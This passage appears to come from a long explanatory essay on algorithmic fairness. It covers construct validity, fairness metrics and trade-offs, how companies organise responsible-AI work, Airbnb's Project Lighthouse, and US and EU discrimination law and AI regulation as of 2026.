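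Data can show that cost is a poor target if the programme is meant for the sickest patients, and a trial could test the programme's assumption that those patients will benefit most. But data can't determine whom the programme should serve, and each target would select a different set of patients. The manufacturer's choice of cost was reasonable for a client that mainly wanted to save money. A hospital that wanted to prevent emergencies might choose avoidable cost, and one that wanted to relieve illness might count chronic conditions.

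### Whether a number means what people think it means

*Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) describes such mistakes in terms borrowed from the social sciences. A construct is something that people can't observe directly, such as a patient's need for care, a teacher's effectiveness or a defendant's risk of reoffending, so they infer it from things they can observe. The resulting number has construct validity to the extent that it captures the construct. It also has to be reliable, meaning that it stays much the same when the construct hasn't changed. A New York teacher with more than 26 years' experience scored 6 out of 100 on a measure of effectiveness one year and 96 the next.

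Jacobs and Wallach divide construct validity into seven aspects:

| Aspect | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Face validity | Do the numbers look plausible? | People with high incomes mostly do have high social status |
| Content validity | Does the measure cover the construct, and only that? | Spending reflects access to care as well as illness |
| Convergent validity | Does it agree with other sound measures? | A teacher got a low score despite excellent reviews from her principal, colleagues and pupils' parents |
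| Discriminant validity | Does it pick up something else by mistake? | Predicted need for care followed race in an unexpected direction |
| Predictive validity | Does it predict related facts that it did not use? | Patients with equal predicted costs were not equally healthy |
| Hypothesis validity | Does it fit what people already know about the construct? | Income tracks health, but many students with low incomes are in good health |
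| Consequential validity | What happens when people use it? | Teachers "teach to the test" |

Engineers can make several of these checks themselves. For example, the British benefits system Universal Credit counted a claimant's income over monthly periods that started from the date they applied. If wages of £1,000 arrived on 30 March and again on 29 April, both could fall in the same period, and the system would treat them as a monthly income of £2,000 and cut the benefit. Nobody would defend that result on principle, and testing whether the system always calculated the same income from the same salary, whatever the date of the claim, would have revealed the error.

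Judging content validity requires someone who knows the field. Consequential validity also requires people to decide, as Jacobs and Wallach put it, "What world do we wish to live in?" Because validity is a matter of degree, someone has to judge how much is enough for a given use. The same questions arise when companies use one language model to grade another's answers, a practice that *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) examines with this framework.

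Fairness is a construct whose meaning people have disputed for millennia. Jacobs and Wallach argue that the COMPAS dispute was about values, and that its mathematical form hid the choice between those values from the people it would affect most. They seem right about the choice between equal precision and equal error rates, but whether arrests are a good measure of crime is largely a factual question.

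Even a valid score covers only part of what happens to people. *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst, boyd and colleagues, 2019) names five traps that engineers fall into when they leave out the rest. The framing trap is to model the software but ignore the people who act on its output. Suppose a hiring screen passes 40 of 100 women and 40 of 100 men, and recruiters then reject 16 of those women and four of those men. The screen has an impact ratio of 1, but the ratio for the whole process is 24/36 = 0.67. Judges also follow risk scores only some of the time, so a guarantee about the scores may not hold for the people judges detain.

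The portability trap is to reuse a definition of fairness in a setting it doesn't suit, such as another industry or even another court district. The formalism trap is to treat a formula as if it fully captured a social concept. Under US disparate impact law, for example, the four-fifths calculation is only a first step, and the outcome also depends on the employer's justification and on whether a less discriminatory alternative exists. The ripple effect trap is to overlook how people and institutions change once the system is in use, and the solutionism trap is to assume that the solution must be technical.

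Engineers can avoid some of these traps by measuring more. A company with records of its recruiters' decisions can calculate the ratio of 0.67 as easily as the ratio of 1, and Selbst and colleagues recommend this wider view. But every model leaves something out. In *Misabstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, De Troya, Kernahan and colleagues (2025) accept that large organisations can't work without simplifying, and ask who decides which details are relevant. They examined a tender for a system to recommend jobs to users of a public employment service, and traced how omissions in its requirements affected the institution, its staff and the algorithm. Engineers who win such a contract start from a description of the problem that someone else wrote.

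### Which groups, how large a gap, and whether to launch

The choice of which groups to compare affects how close to equality engineers can get. Bell and colleagues prove that dividing groups further never narrows the largest difference in base rates and usually widens it. If 30% of a minority has some trait, the figure might be 20% for its women and 40% for its men. A company that checks these smaller groups will find near-equality harder to reach, which gives it a reason to leave them out. Bell and colleagues say their result does not justify leaving them out.

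Someone also has to decide who belongs to each group. Obermeyer and colleagues classified patients as Black if they identified as Black, and as white only if they gave no other race or ethnicity, so their main comparison left out most Hispanic patients. Jacobs and Wallach point out that categories of race and gender vary between cultures and over time. They prefer asking people directly and warn that guessing these traits from other data can itself cause harm.

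A gap may also shrink when an auditor compares only people who are alike in other respects. Ferrara describes a system whose rankings follow gender only because gender is correlated with education, and proposes testing whether a link remains after adjusting for such factors. The test can't determine whether education is a legitimate reason to rank people for a particular job. Evidence can sometimes help settle whether a factor is legitimate. For example, records of New York police stops showed that some of the officers' stated reasons were poor predictors of whether a person had a weapon. The decision is harder when a factor does predict performance but people acquired it through unequal schooling.

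Chouldechova's identity means that every imperfect system fails the zero-gap test of Ahmad and colleagues whenever base rates differ, so the result is known before the system is built. Allowing some gap avoids this, but how large a gap is acceptable depends on what the system is used for. In the second group of 1,000, a gap of five percentage points in the false positive rate amounts to 40 people. That may be acceptable if the system offers them tutoring they don't need, but intolerable if it sends them to jail. People sometimes want a gap, as when a support programme deliberately favours a disadvantaged group.

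The decision to launch a system combines all of these questions. Jacobs and Wallach hold that nobody should use a measurement where its consequences would compromise values people want to uphold. They argue that COMPAS, because it relies on arrests, can only make racist policing worse. Chouldechova is more favourable to such tools. She notes that data-driven risk scores tend to be more accurate than professional judgement, and says people should make sure the scores are free of biases that would do harm in a particular use rather than abandon them over bad headlines.

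Part of this disagreement is factual. Researchers can compare the decisions judges make with and without a risk score, and the harm also depends on what a high score leads to. Some scores are used to direct offenders towards help, and a false positive then harms them much less than a longer sentence would, so "can only" is too strong. But comparing accuracy cannot show whether a court is entitled to lengthen one person's sentence because other people with similar records reoffended.

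### Letting someone else choose from a menu

Engineers can reasonably reply that they don't have to make the value judgements themselves, because they can work out the consequences of each option and let a manager, a court or a legislature choose. The table of three settings for the two groups is a small example. A legislator who has never seen the mathematical identity behind it can still compare 100 wrong flags with 25, and 100 missed people with 400.

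Bell and colleagues provide a tool that helps to draw up such a menu before anyone trains a model. For accuracy and the two error rates, they also derive a formula for the share of all possible pairs of error rates at which groups can be nearly equal:

share = 4t/d − 4(t/d)²

where d is the difference in base rates and t is the tolerance. With base rates 30 points apart, a tolerance of five points leaves 56% of the pairs open, and a tolerance of two points leaves 25%. Many of those pairs belong to useless models. Flipping a coin, for example, treats both groups equally by all three metrics. Still, the calculation shows the people who set the tolerance how much freedom they are giving up, and a choice made in the open is easier to challenge than a default setting in the code.

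The menu has two main weaknesses. First, whoever picks from it may not be the person affected by the system's errors. If the engineers hand it to the company buying the system, applicants or patients have no more say than before. Second, someone has already decided which options to include. The menu will usually offer different settings of one model, and leave out hiring another recruiter, enlarging the care programme so that more than 3% of patients qualify automatically, or having no system at all.

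The options an engineer offers a client also depend on the target variable. For the health risk score, the engineer would probably have used cost, the outcome in the data. The client would have seen that Black and white patients with the same score cost about the same, and could have chosen any of the thresholds offered without learning that the Black patients were sicker.

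## How do engineering, product, legal and ethics staff share the work inside a company?

Several people in a company usually share the choices that mathematics can't settle. A product manager decides what the system is for, a data scientist measures how well it performs, a lawyer looks for legal risks, and an executive is concerned with the launch date. Some companies also employ ethics staff to raise problems the others might miss.

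*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of people who do this work, the latest from August 2025. The studies cover "responsible AI", which includes privacy, safety and transparency as well as fairness. In the earlier studies, many practitioners had never tested a model for fairness. Those who had were often reacting to a public incident, or had a colleague who cared about the subject. Some companies told their staff to "respond to, and ideally avoid, public calamities" rather than look for biases. Studies from 2023 onwards describe more regular testing. Fairness specialists at some companies have set up standard procedures for it, and many teams now check their training data for bias while still deciding what to build.

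Yet more than 120 of the 161 studies report that companies give responsible AI a lower priority than other AI development. Both findings can be true, because a company can test every system before launch without ever delaying a launch because of the results.

A test also achieves little if the people who run it don't understand it. More than 120 studies found gaps in practitioners' expertise or training. In a 2023 study, many practitioners ran every fairness metric in their software toolkit without knowing what each one meant, then justified the model with the ones they had picked. A team that works this way will often find a metric on which its model looks good, as the hiring screen in the earlier example does on precision.

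Of the 161 studies, 106 used interviews, with 27 participants on average, and only two ran controlled experiments. Interviews can show how a team comes to skip a check and what reasons people give, but not how common this is. A problem reported in three-quarters of the studies may not affect three-quarters of companies. Interviews also can't show whether a new procedure makes systems fairer, which would require a comparison with similar teams that don't use it. People who agree to talk to researchers about fairness probably care about it more than their colleagues do, so testing may be rarer than the recent studies suggest.

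One researcher interviewed the same 26 people in 2020 and 2023, which gives stronger evidence of change than comparing different samples. The interviewees described a broad shift towards treating AI ethics as important. But only nine of the 161 studies included participants from Asia, and most looked at older kinds of machine learning rather than generative AI.

### One launch, from the brief to the release

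Suppose a software firm is building a hiring screen for a large employer. The firm's product manager and the employer agree that the screen should predict which applicants the employer's recruiters would have hired. In doing so, they choose the target variable, perhaps before any engineer has seen the data.

Someone has to turn a general wish for fairness into a requirement that engineers can build and test. For *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle*, Boufaied, Nguyen and De Souza Santos (2025) asked 26 practitioners which people interpret such requirements. Nine said technical or domain experts, seven said teams drawn from several functions, and four said managers. The difference between nine and seven means little in so small a sample. Most participants were engineers, data scientists or researchers, who may not know what managers discuss among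 themselves. The researchers did not mention fairness when recruiting, so the group probably contains fewer fairness enthusiasts than most such samples.

In the example, the firm leaves the interpretation to its data scientist, who must also pick a metric. Only three of the 26 practitioners reported using explicit fairness metrics. Eleven relied on general measures of performance, such as accuracy, and 12 described little or no evaluation of fairness. One said at first that a model was fair if its accuracy was above 80%. The hiring screen correctly assesses 74% of all applicants, but 80% of the men and 68% of the women, so a data scientist who calculated only overall accuracy would miss the gap.

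Suppose this data scientist calculates an impact ratio of 0.6 and asks for three more weeks to look for a better model. Boufaied and colleagues asked how teams weigh fairness against performance, usability and deadlines. In 16 of the 26 interviews, fairness played no part in the decision. Six participants treated it as negotiable and four as a core value. "Fairness is the last priority", said one AI researcher, but an AI consultant would extend the deadline if the data could not be made fair. A computer vision engineer would deliver on time and tell the supervisor or customer which fairness problems remained. This lets the client decide whether to wait, but the applicants still have no say.

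A data science manager in the same study said that fairness would lose out "unless fairness was explicitly framed as a product requirement". If that is typical, the product manager had already strongly influenced the outcome by agreeing the brief. If the contract had required an impact ratio of at least 0.8, the screen would have counted as unfinished on 1 June. Without that requirement, the data scientist is asking to delay a product that meets its specification.

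The request then goes to someone responsible for revenue. Deng and colleagues found in their review that leaders often resist responsible AI work when it would cost money or delay a launch. Staff indifference doesn't seem to be the main obstacle. In a 2022 survey that the review cites, AI practitioners tended to put fairness ahead of performance, while the general public leaned towards safety and privacy. Start-ups are the least able to delay a launch, because missing a deadline may threaten their survival.

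Staff who want the extra weeks can appeal to the company's reputation, its customers or the law. Two studies in the review found that work on explaining models gained support once customers visibly wanted it, so the employer in the example may have more influence over the delay than anyone at the firm. But managers who accept fairness because it is profitable may drop it if that changes. The review cites companies that adopted fairness tools mainly for public relations.

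Companies that already have lawyers and compliance staff take legal arguments for bias testing seriously, but lawyers may also discourage testing because they worry about creating evidence against the company or collecting demographic data. A legal duty to test doesn't guarantee that the test will be competent. In finance, human resources and health care, companies often made fairness testing a formal requirement but rarely assigned people with the expertise to do it. It remains unclear how lawyers and executives make these decisions, because researchers have mostly interviewed engineers, designers and responsible AI specialists.

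### Bridging work, and where it fails

The data scientist in the example also has to explain why 0.6 is a problem. *Investigating Practices and Opportunities for Cross-functional Collaboration around AI Fairness* (Deng, Yildirim and colleagues, 2023) examines how people in different roles make themselves understood. The researchers interviewed 17 practitioners and then held five workshops. In all, 23 people from 17 companies took part, including data scientists, engineers, designers, product managers and subject experts, but no lawyers. All the participants had already worked on fairness with people in other roles.

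The researchers use "bridging work" to mean building a shared understanding of fairness and agreeing on how to assess it. One product manager turned regular team meetings into "co-evaluation meetings", in which engineers and product staff reviewed the model's false positive and false negative rates and discussed what each error would mean in use. The same manager also added examples from the team's own product, which detects sentiment in text, to the company's general fairness guidelines. A data scientist in health care worked with user researchers, who study how people use a product, on a glossary that explained fairness metrics through real situations. A designer used a deck of cards with a hundred ethics questions to get colleagues talking about whom a product might harm.

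These efforts address different gaps in understanding between roles. Engineers tended to look at a model's output without considering how it would affect customers. Designers and product managers knew what customers worried about but often couldn't turn those worries into a test. Sometimes people used the same word for different things. One designer said that talk about fairness "stayed at a superficial level" when colleagues had not settled what it meant for their users. A subject expert discovered that some colleagues had never heard of representational harms, in which a system stereotypes, demeans or erases a group. Someone who thinks of bias only as a gap in error rates is unlikely to look for these harms.

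Engineers accept a concern more easily when it is translated into a number, but some of the meaning gets lost. One product manager scored features from 1 to 10 and gave a low score to any that lacked a fairness analysis, because "Engineers, they just don't like low scores". This usefully rewards teams for doing the analysis, but a feature with a large disparity could presumably still score well if the team had documented it. Another product manager found that a measure of disparity made it much easier to talk to data scientists, but admitted that it lost many of the nuances of fairness.

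Bridging teams also takes time that employers seldom count. A machine learning engineer at a small start-up kept getting the same questions about fairness, and used their spare time to write a crash course for colleagues. The company made it part of the training for new employees, but the engineer said that leaders usually overlooked such work. When a designer scheduled a second workshop on fairness, a data scientist asked whether the first hadn't already given them the answer. Most of the companies left fairness out of annual staff evaluations, so the work fell to a few motivated people, and it may well stop when they leave.

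### A central team, embedded specialists or a review board

A company can put its fairness specialists in a central team that advises every product, put them inside product teams, or set up a board that reviews systems before release. Many large companies could do all three. Researchers have done little to compare these arrangements, so a comparison has to rely mostly on what practitioners report.

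A central team can build up expertise and notice when the same problem appears in several products. It is also less tied to any one product's deadline. But practitioners in the review by Deng and colleagues describe these teams as severely understaffed, and product teams often set the timetable and budget. Some specialists had time for only superficial checks. If a central team first sees the hiring screen in late May, it can measure the gap but do little about the choice to imitate past recruiters.

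An embedded specialist could have questioned that choice while the product manager was writing the brief. Working with the team every day also makes bridging easier. The drawback is a lack of independence, since the specialist may report to the manager who promised the screen by 1 June. If the company judges staff by what they ship, asking for a delay could harm the specialist's career.

A review board can in principle delay a release, and it can include people from outside the company. The review cites a proposal for "Algorithm Review Boards", modeled on the boards that approve research on human subjects. These boards are still fairly rare and often lack clear authority, resources or a connection to everyday development. If a board can only advise, the executive who wants to launch still makes the decision.

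One data scientist's experience in a 2023 study by Deng and colleagues suggests that making fairness checks part of the launch process matters more than how the company is organised. The data scientist had written a checklist to help product teams look for racial bias, but the company repeatedly refused to adopt it. Every team already had to answer ten questions about privacy before a launch, and the privacy team agreed to add some about fairness, which then became mandatory too. Colleagues from other teams began to ask how they could help. The data scientist doubted that the arrangement would last without more resources from senior leaders. Requiring teams to answer questions is also weaker than requiring them to fix the problems they find.

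Any of these arrangements can become a formality. Deng and colleagues cite Edelman's research on how employers responded to anti-discrimination laws by expanding their human resources departments. The new procedures could satisfy the law without changing how employers treated people, and courts sometimes accepted them as evidence of diligence. The review therefore recommends making named people responsible for results, giving them staff, and setting out where they can take a concern that their manager rejects. In the hiring example, someone other than the product manager would need the power to delay the release, and the schedule would need time for repairs. A company could check whether its process has any effect by counting the launches that the process has delayed or changed.

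### Does it matter who the engineers are?

People often blame biased systems on the narrow range of people who build them, and suggest hiring a more varied team. *Biased Programmers?* (Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues, 2020) tested this idea in a field experiment with about 400 machine learning engineers. About 80% were taking a university bootcamp, where the task was a graded assignment, and 60 were freelancers hired online. Each engineer had to build a model that predicted people's maths test scores from the kind of biographical details found in a job application. The researchers then applied the models to 20,000 people whose real scores they knew, giving them 8.2 million predictions to check.

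They assigned the engineers at random to four groups:

| Group | Training data | Extra help |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Biased sample | None |
| 2 | Representative sample | None |
| 3 | Biased sample | A reminder that algorithms can be biased |
| 4 | Biased sample | The reminder and a plain-language paper on correcting a biased sample |

The biased sample, which *Biased Programmers?* (2020) calls a "dataset of convenience", contained people who fit common expectations about who is good at maths. Within each group, the researchers also varied the rewards for accurate predictions. To test for discrimination by sex, they compared the predictions for pairs of people who were identical except for their sex.

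Cowgill and colleagues found that biased predictions came mostly from biased data. About a third of the benefit of better data came from engineers working longer and responding more to rewards when they had it. The study found no evidence that women, minority engineers, or engineers with low scores on a test of implicit bias about gender and careers wrote less biased code. Reminding engineers about bias made their predictions more accurate, but mainly by making them less erratic rather than less biased. Some engineers also received a technical paper on reducing bias, which helped those who understood it. Most did not follow its advice, and their models turned out worse than those of engineers who had received only the reminder.

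The group's make-up did matter when predictions were averaged. Two men's models tended to make similar errors, so averaging their predictions did little to cancel them, while averaging a man's and a woman's predictions improved the results. Suppose that two engineers' predictions are each typically off by 10 points in either direction. Their average will typically be off by about 7 points (10/√2) if their errors are unrelated, but still by 10 if their errors are identical. Averaging can't remove an error that both models share, so if the data lead both engineers to underrate women by 5 points, the average will too.

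This is unusually strong evidence, because the researchers assigned the data and the help at random and knew the true scores. They could not assign an engineer's sex or race at random, and only about 5% of the engineers, around 20 people, were Black or Latino, so the result for those groups is weak. More importantly, the researchers had already chosen the target, the data and the people to assess. A varied team might help most by questioning those choices, for example asking whether a maths score is a sensible thing to hire on. The engineers worked alone on a fixed task, so the study can't show whether that happens. It does suggest that hiring more women as programmers, without improving the data, is unlikely to make a hiring model fair to women.

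### Airbnb's Project Lighthouse

The rental platform Airbnb is one of the few companies to have published repeated measurements of a racial gap and what it did to address the gap. It had a civil rights audit in 2016 and announced Project Lighthouse, which set out to measure the gap, in 2020. It developed the project with Color Of Change, a racial justice organisation, and took advice from other civil rights and privacy groups. Much of the gap may come from hosts who turn guests down rather than from a model, but Airbnb's software decides what hosts see and which bookings need their approval.

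The team needed to know guests' race without asking them. Airbnb sends profile photos and first names to an outside contractor, who records the race they suggest. The photos, names and other details that could identify an account are removed before a specialised team at Airbnb sees the answers. A host who discriminates is reacting to a name and a face, so the team needs to measure perceived race. Guessing suits that purpose, although Jacobs and Wallach warn that it is usually a poor substitute for asking.

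The metric is the booking success rate, the share of attempts to reserve a place that end in a confirmed booking. According to Fortune (2022), the first results came from a random sample of 750,000 requests made in 2021. Airbnb's *2024 Project Lighthouse Update* (2024) compares them with the results for 2023. The last two rows below follow from its figures:

| | 2021 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate, guests perceived as Black | 91.4% | 94.8% |
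| Success rate, guests perceived as white | 94.1% | 96.2% |
| Gap in percentage points | 2.7 | 1.4 |
| Impact ratio | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Black guests' failure rate divided by white guests' | 1.46 | 1.37 |

Airbnb presents the result as a near halving of the gap in success rates between Black and white guests. The improvement is smaller when measured by failures. Black guests were 46% more likely than white guests to fail to get a booking in 2021 and 37% more likely in 2023. Both years' results would have passed the four-fifths rule, but an Airbnb director called the 2021 gap "unacceptable", so the company held itself to a stricter standard.

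Measuring the gap also helped Airbnb's staff find possible causes. Guests perceived as Black or Latino were less likely to have reviews from earlier stays, and guests without reviews were less likely to get a booking, so Airbnb made it easier for everyone on a trip to receive reviews, not only the person who booked. Some hosts allowed instant booking only for guests whom every past host had recommended, so the company introduced a broader definition of a good record. It also made pending requests more prominent, so that fewer went unanswered. A permanent, central anti-discrimination team works on such changes with the engineers, designers and data scientists, which gives it regular access to product development.

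Airbnb credits these changes with part of the improvement, but their effect on the gap is uncertain because success rates rose for every group and the update describes no comparison group. The changes also suited the business, as Airbnb believes that updates informed by the project supported hundreds of thousands of bookings over two years. The case is therefore weak evidence of what Airbnb would do if a remedy lost it money, for example, if a rule against refusing guests drove many hosts away. Airbnb describes the civil rights groups' role as guidance and feedback, which suggests that it kept decisions about such remedies for itself.

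An average, such as the 94.8% success rate, also can't settle what happened to a particular guest. In July, *Atlanta Woman Sues Airbnb, After Alleged Denial To Rent* (Michelle, 2026) reported that a Black woman in Georgia was suing the company and a property owner over an alleged refusal to rent to her because of her race. To decide her claim, a court will need evidence about that booking.

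## What does the law decide, and what does it leave to organisations?

Much of discrimination law concerns individual cases like the Georgia woman's, but legislators have also made some general choices about bias. They have listed the protected attributes, banned certain reasons for a decision and specified who must justify a gap between groups, but they have seldom named a fairness metric or said how large a gap may be. New York City's audit law, which specifies impact ratios, is a partial exception. Companies therefore choose most of their metrics themselves, and may learn only years later whether a judge finds them relevant.

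### Reasons and results in US law

US law has two main tests for discrimination. The first is disparate treatment, which means treating someone differently because of a protected attribute. An employer that rejects a woman because she is a woman fails this test even if it hires women and men at equal rates, so a good impact ratio is no defence to her claim.

Disparate impact concerns results, whatever the employer intended. The Supreme Court recognised it in 1971 in *Griggs v. Duke Power*. The company had required a high-school diploma and passing scores on two tests for its better jobs. These requirements kept out far more Black than white workers, and the company couldn't show that they were related to job performance.

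Congress wrote the disparate impact test into Title VII in 1991. The person suing must first show that a particular practice causes a disparity, for which the statute sets no minimum percentage. The employer must then show that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity. Even if it does, the person suing can win by pointing to a less discriminatory alternative that the employer refused to adopt. Engineers can calculate the disparity and search for alternatives, but a recruiter or supervisor usually knows more about whether the practice is related to the job.

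The two tests can conflict when a company tries to close a gap. A lower pass mark for women would improve the hiring screen's impact ratio, but the 1991 law also bars employers from using different cut-off scores for different sexes or races. This makes one of the standard technical fixes unlawful in US hiring.

An organisation's legal freedom to correct for bias also depends on when it acts. In 2003 New Haven, Connecticut, gave its firefighters promotion exams. White candidates did much better than Black candidates, and the city threw out the results for fear of a disparate impact claim. Firefighters who had done well sued for disparate treatment. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) the Supreme Court ruled for them because the city lacked strong evidence that it would have lost a disparate impact case. The Court added that an employer may consider how to make a test fair to everyone before anyone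 takes it. It is less clear how the ruling applies to retraining a model, but a company probably has more freedom to choose a fairer screening tool before launch than to undo its results afterwards.

### Why European judges avoid fixed numbers

EU law similarly distinguishes direct discrimination, which is adverse treatment based on a protected attribute, from indirect discrimination, which occurs when an "apparently neutral provision, criterion or practice" puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage. The claimant must show that the practice harms the group significantly, and disproportionately compared with others in a similar situation. The organisation must then justify the practice or refute the claim.

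In *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2020) examined how the European Court of Justice and national courts apply these tests, and found few fixed rules. Judges have asked whether a practice affects "considerably more" or "far more" women than men, usually without giving a figure. When the Court has looked at numbers, it has often considered the share of women among the people at a disadvantage. It found 80% enough in one case and about 87% in two others. In 1995 an Advocate General, who advises the Court, wrote that 60% would "probably be quite insufficient".

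The hiring screen rejects 70 women and 50 men, so women make up 58% of the people it rejects. The claim would probably fail under the Advocate General's standard. But judges have also asked whether a "considerably smaller" share of women than men can meet a requirement, and here the shares are 30% and 50%. They may also accept a smaller disparity as evidence of discrimination if it has lasted for years. A claim against a screen that clearly fails the US four-fifths rule could therefore succeed or fail in Europe, depending on which comparison the judge considers appropriate.

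The choice of whom to compare is just as open. Wachter and colleagues take the example of a job at Amazon, which faced accusations of using a biased hiring algorithm. The right comparison might be with everyone the advertisement could reach, everyone who applied, or only qualified applicants. In one case the Court rejected figures showing that women did most of the part-time work in Berlin, because the rule in dispute applied to all of Germany.

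Some of the Court's rulings also depart from what an engineer would do. In a case about a pension rule, it held that a rule can't discriminate through the combined effect of age and sexual orientation if it doesn't discriminate on either ground alone. The company described earlier hires 60% of white men and Black women but 40% of Black men and white women. Comparing all four groups gives a ratio of 0.67, yet under this reasoning the company would seem to have no case to answer. In a Danish case about extra identity checks on some loan applicants from outside the EU, the Court refused to presume someone's ethnic origin from their country of birth, which many engineers would treat as an obvious proxy.

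Wachter and colleagues conclude that software can't decide whether a system is lawful in Europe, because the law deliberately leaves that decision to judges who know the facts and the local history. They think this flexibility is desirable but warn that, without an official metric, a company can choose the one that makes its system look best.

The flexibility also worked better when people could recognise discrimination by intuition. The Court once found without statistics that a German preference for applicants who had done military service put women at a disadvantage, because only men had to serve. Nobody has such an intuition about a model with hundreds of inputs, and a rejected applicant may not know that a model was involved.

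Their remedy is a standard statistic, conditional demographic disparity, with no standard threshold. It compares a group's share of the people rejected with its share of the people accepted, among people who are alike in some relevant respect. Women make up 58% of the applicants the hiring screen rejects and 38% of those it passes. An analyst would repeat this comparison among applicants with similar qualifications, for example. Judges would still decide which factors to hold constant and how large a difference matters.

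This division of labour seems sensible, and it makes the conclusion narrower than the title suggests. Engineers can automate the measurement, but a passing score can't prove that a system is lawful. *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law* (2023) criticises both computer scientists and judges for often leaving their value judgements unstated.

### The US credit rule of 2026

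Politicians and regulators can also change what counts as discrimination while a system stays the same. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act bans discrimination against people who apply for loans. For nearly 50 years, regulators read it as covering disparate impact, which credit law calls the "effects test". The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) ended that reading, effective 21 July 2026. The official summary of the CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) presents the change as clarifying the statute's obligations.

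The bureau bases its argument on the wording of the Act, which bans discrimination "on the basis of" certain attributes. According to KPMG (2026), the bureau concluded that this phrase does not refer to the effects of an action. The rule also carries out presidential orders on fair lending. Winthrop & Weinstine's *CFPB Finalizes Rule to Eliminate Disparate Impact from Regulation B* (2026) predicts lower compliance and litigation risk for banks.

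Opponents reply that Congress has not changed the statute. The National Fair Housing Alliance warns that lenders will be freer to use harmful policies and algorithms. Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) reported that the Alliance sued to overturn the rule on 27 May, together with the community group Rise Economy and two firms that test lenders' models for bias, BLDS and SolasAI. The plaintiffs argue that the bureau exceeded its authority. According to Mayer Brown (2026), they also allege that the Alliance's work with lenders on disparate impact will stop because lenders will no longer have a reason to take part. The testing firms have a commercial interest in the outcome, but the allegation is plausible because much of the demand for bias testing comes from fear of liability.

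The rule also shows how little a consultation may achieve. The bureau received roughly 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, and adopted the rule as proposed, according to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026).

Lenders can still face disparate impact claims under other laws. The Supreme Court held in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act allows these claims, and many state laws do too. Suppose a bank uses one model for mortgages and car loans, with the same gap between Black and white applicants in both. A rejected mortgage applicant can bring a federal disparate impact claim under the Fair Housing Act. Under the bureau's reading, a rejected car buyer can't bring one under the credit statute and would have to rely on state law or prove disparate treatment. Mondaq's *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized* (2026) therefore advises lenders not to abandon disparate-impact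 analysis altogether.

### Colorado's change of course

In 2024 Colorado became the first US state to pass a broad law against algorithmic discrimination. According to News From The States, it would have required companies to assess risks, take reasonable steps to protect people from discrimination and publish details of how they used AI. The law never took effect. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that a federal court blocked enforcement on 27 April 2026, two months before the start date. On 14 May Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that applies to decisions from 1 January 2027.

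The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) covers systems that materially influence decisions about jobs, housing, loans, insurance, education, health care and essential public services, with some exemptions. A deployer must tell people that it uses such a system. If the result is unfavourable, the deployer has 30 days to explain the decision and the system's role in plain language. The person can correct factual errors in the data and ask for a human review, "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must have authority to overrule the system and not simply default to its output.

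Companies had complained that the 2024 duties were vague and costly. Polis, who signed both laws, had objected that the 2024 law regulated the results of AI systems regardless of intent. The replacement also had support from outside business, with the civil liberties group ACLU of Colorado testifying in favour (Colorado General Assembly, 2026). The new rights give a rejected applicant something to act on, which a company's internal risk assessment would not.

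But the state dropped the duty to look for gaps between groups. A woman whom the hiring screen rejects can correct a wrong date in her work history, but the act gives her no right to learn that the screen passed 30% of women and 50% of men. A human reviewer who considers only her application may not know either. She can still sue under Colorado's older anti-discrimination laws, and the act makes clear that using an automated system is no excuse. She can't sue for a breach of the new duties, which only the attorney general may enforce. The Colorado General Assembly gave that office $46,190 for the first financial year, assuming the act would require 0.4 of a full-time post.

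### The EU's AI Act after the Omnibus

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, imposes duties that apply before anyone complains. Developers, which the Act calls "providers", must check high-risk systems for biases that are likely to lead to unlawful discrimination, and prevent or correct them. High-risk systems include those that screen job applicants, score borrowers or decide on public benefits. The Act doesn't specify a fairness metric or how large a gap between groups is acceptable.

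These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. In July the European Union postponed them through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems such as hiring screens, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

If a firm starts selling a hiring screen before December 2027, the high-risk rules will not apply to the system until its design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. This gives firms a reason not to redesign an old model to make it fairer, because a substantial redesign may bring the full set of duties, while a competitor that leaves its model alone avoids them. Ordinary discrimination law applies to both firms.

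The Omnibus also makes it easier to measure bias. European data protection law restricts the use of "special categories" of personal data, including ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation. The original Act let providers of high-risk systems use such data to find and correct bias. The Omnibus extends this permission to deployers and to the developers of other AI systems. They must show that no other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would be enough. They must also restrict access to the data, not share them with other parties and delete them once they have corrected the bias.

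Sex and age are not special categories, so the company with the hiring screen never needed this permission to compare women and men, but it would need it to compare ethnic groups. The conditions suit a single test better than years of monitoring, and the ban on access by other parties may make it hard to involve an outside auditor. The text also states that the new permission "does not create any obligation" to look for bias, so an employer that buys a screen may now check it for ethnic bias but does not have to.

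Some deployers must also carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before first using a high-risk system. They have to describe who is likely to be affected, what harm those people could suffer, how people will oversee the system and how complaints will be handled. The requirement applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and deployers that score borrowers or price life and health insurance. An ordinary private employer that uses AI to screen job applicants is exempt. Under the Omnibus, deployers can reuse parts of the impact assessment that data protection law already requires, and the EU's AI Office will provide a questionnaire, possibly with an automated tool. This will save work, but it may also encourage deployers to fill in the form without consulting anyone.

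### Who has to be consulted, and who writes the standards

None of these rules gives affected people a vote on the target variable, the metric or the launch. What they do require differs:

| Rule | Who must act | What affected people get |
|---|---|---|
| Colorado's 2026 act | Companies using covered systems | Notice, an explanation, correction of data and a possible human review, but no consultation |
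| Colorado's 2026 act | The attorney general, when making rules | Public notice, a chance to comment in writing and at least one hearing, with consumer advocates among those involved |
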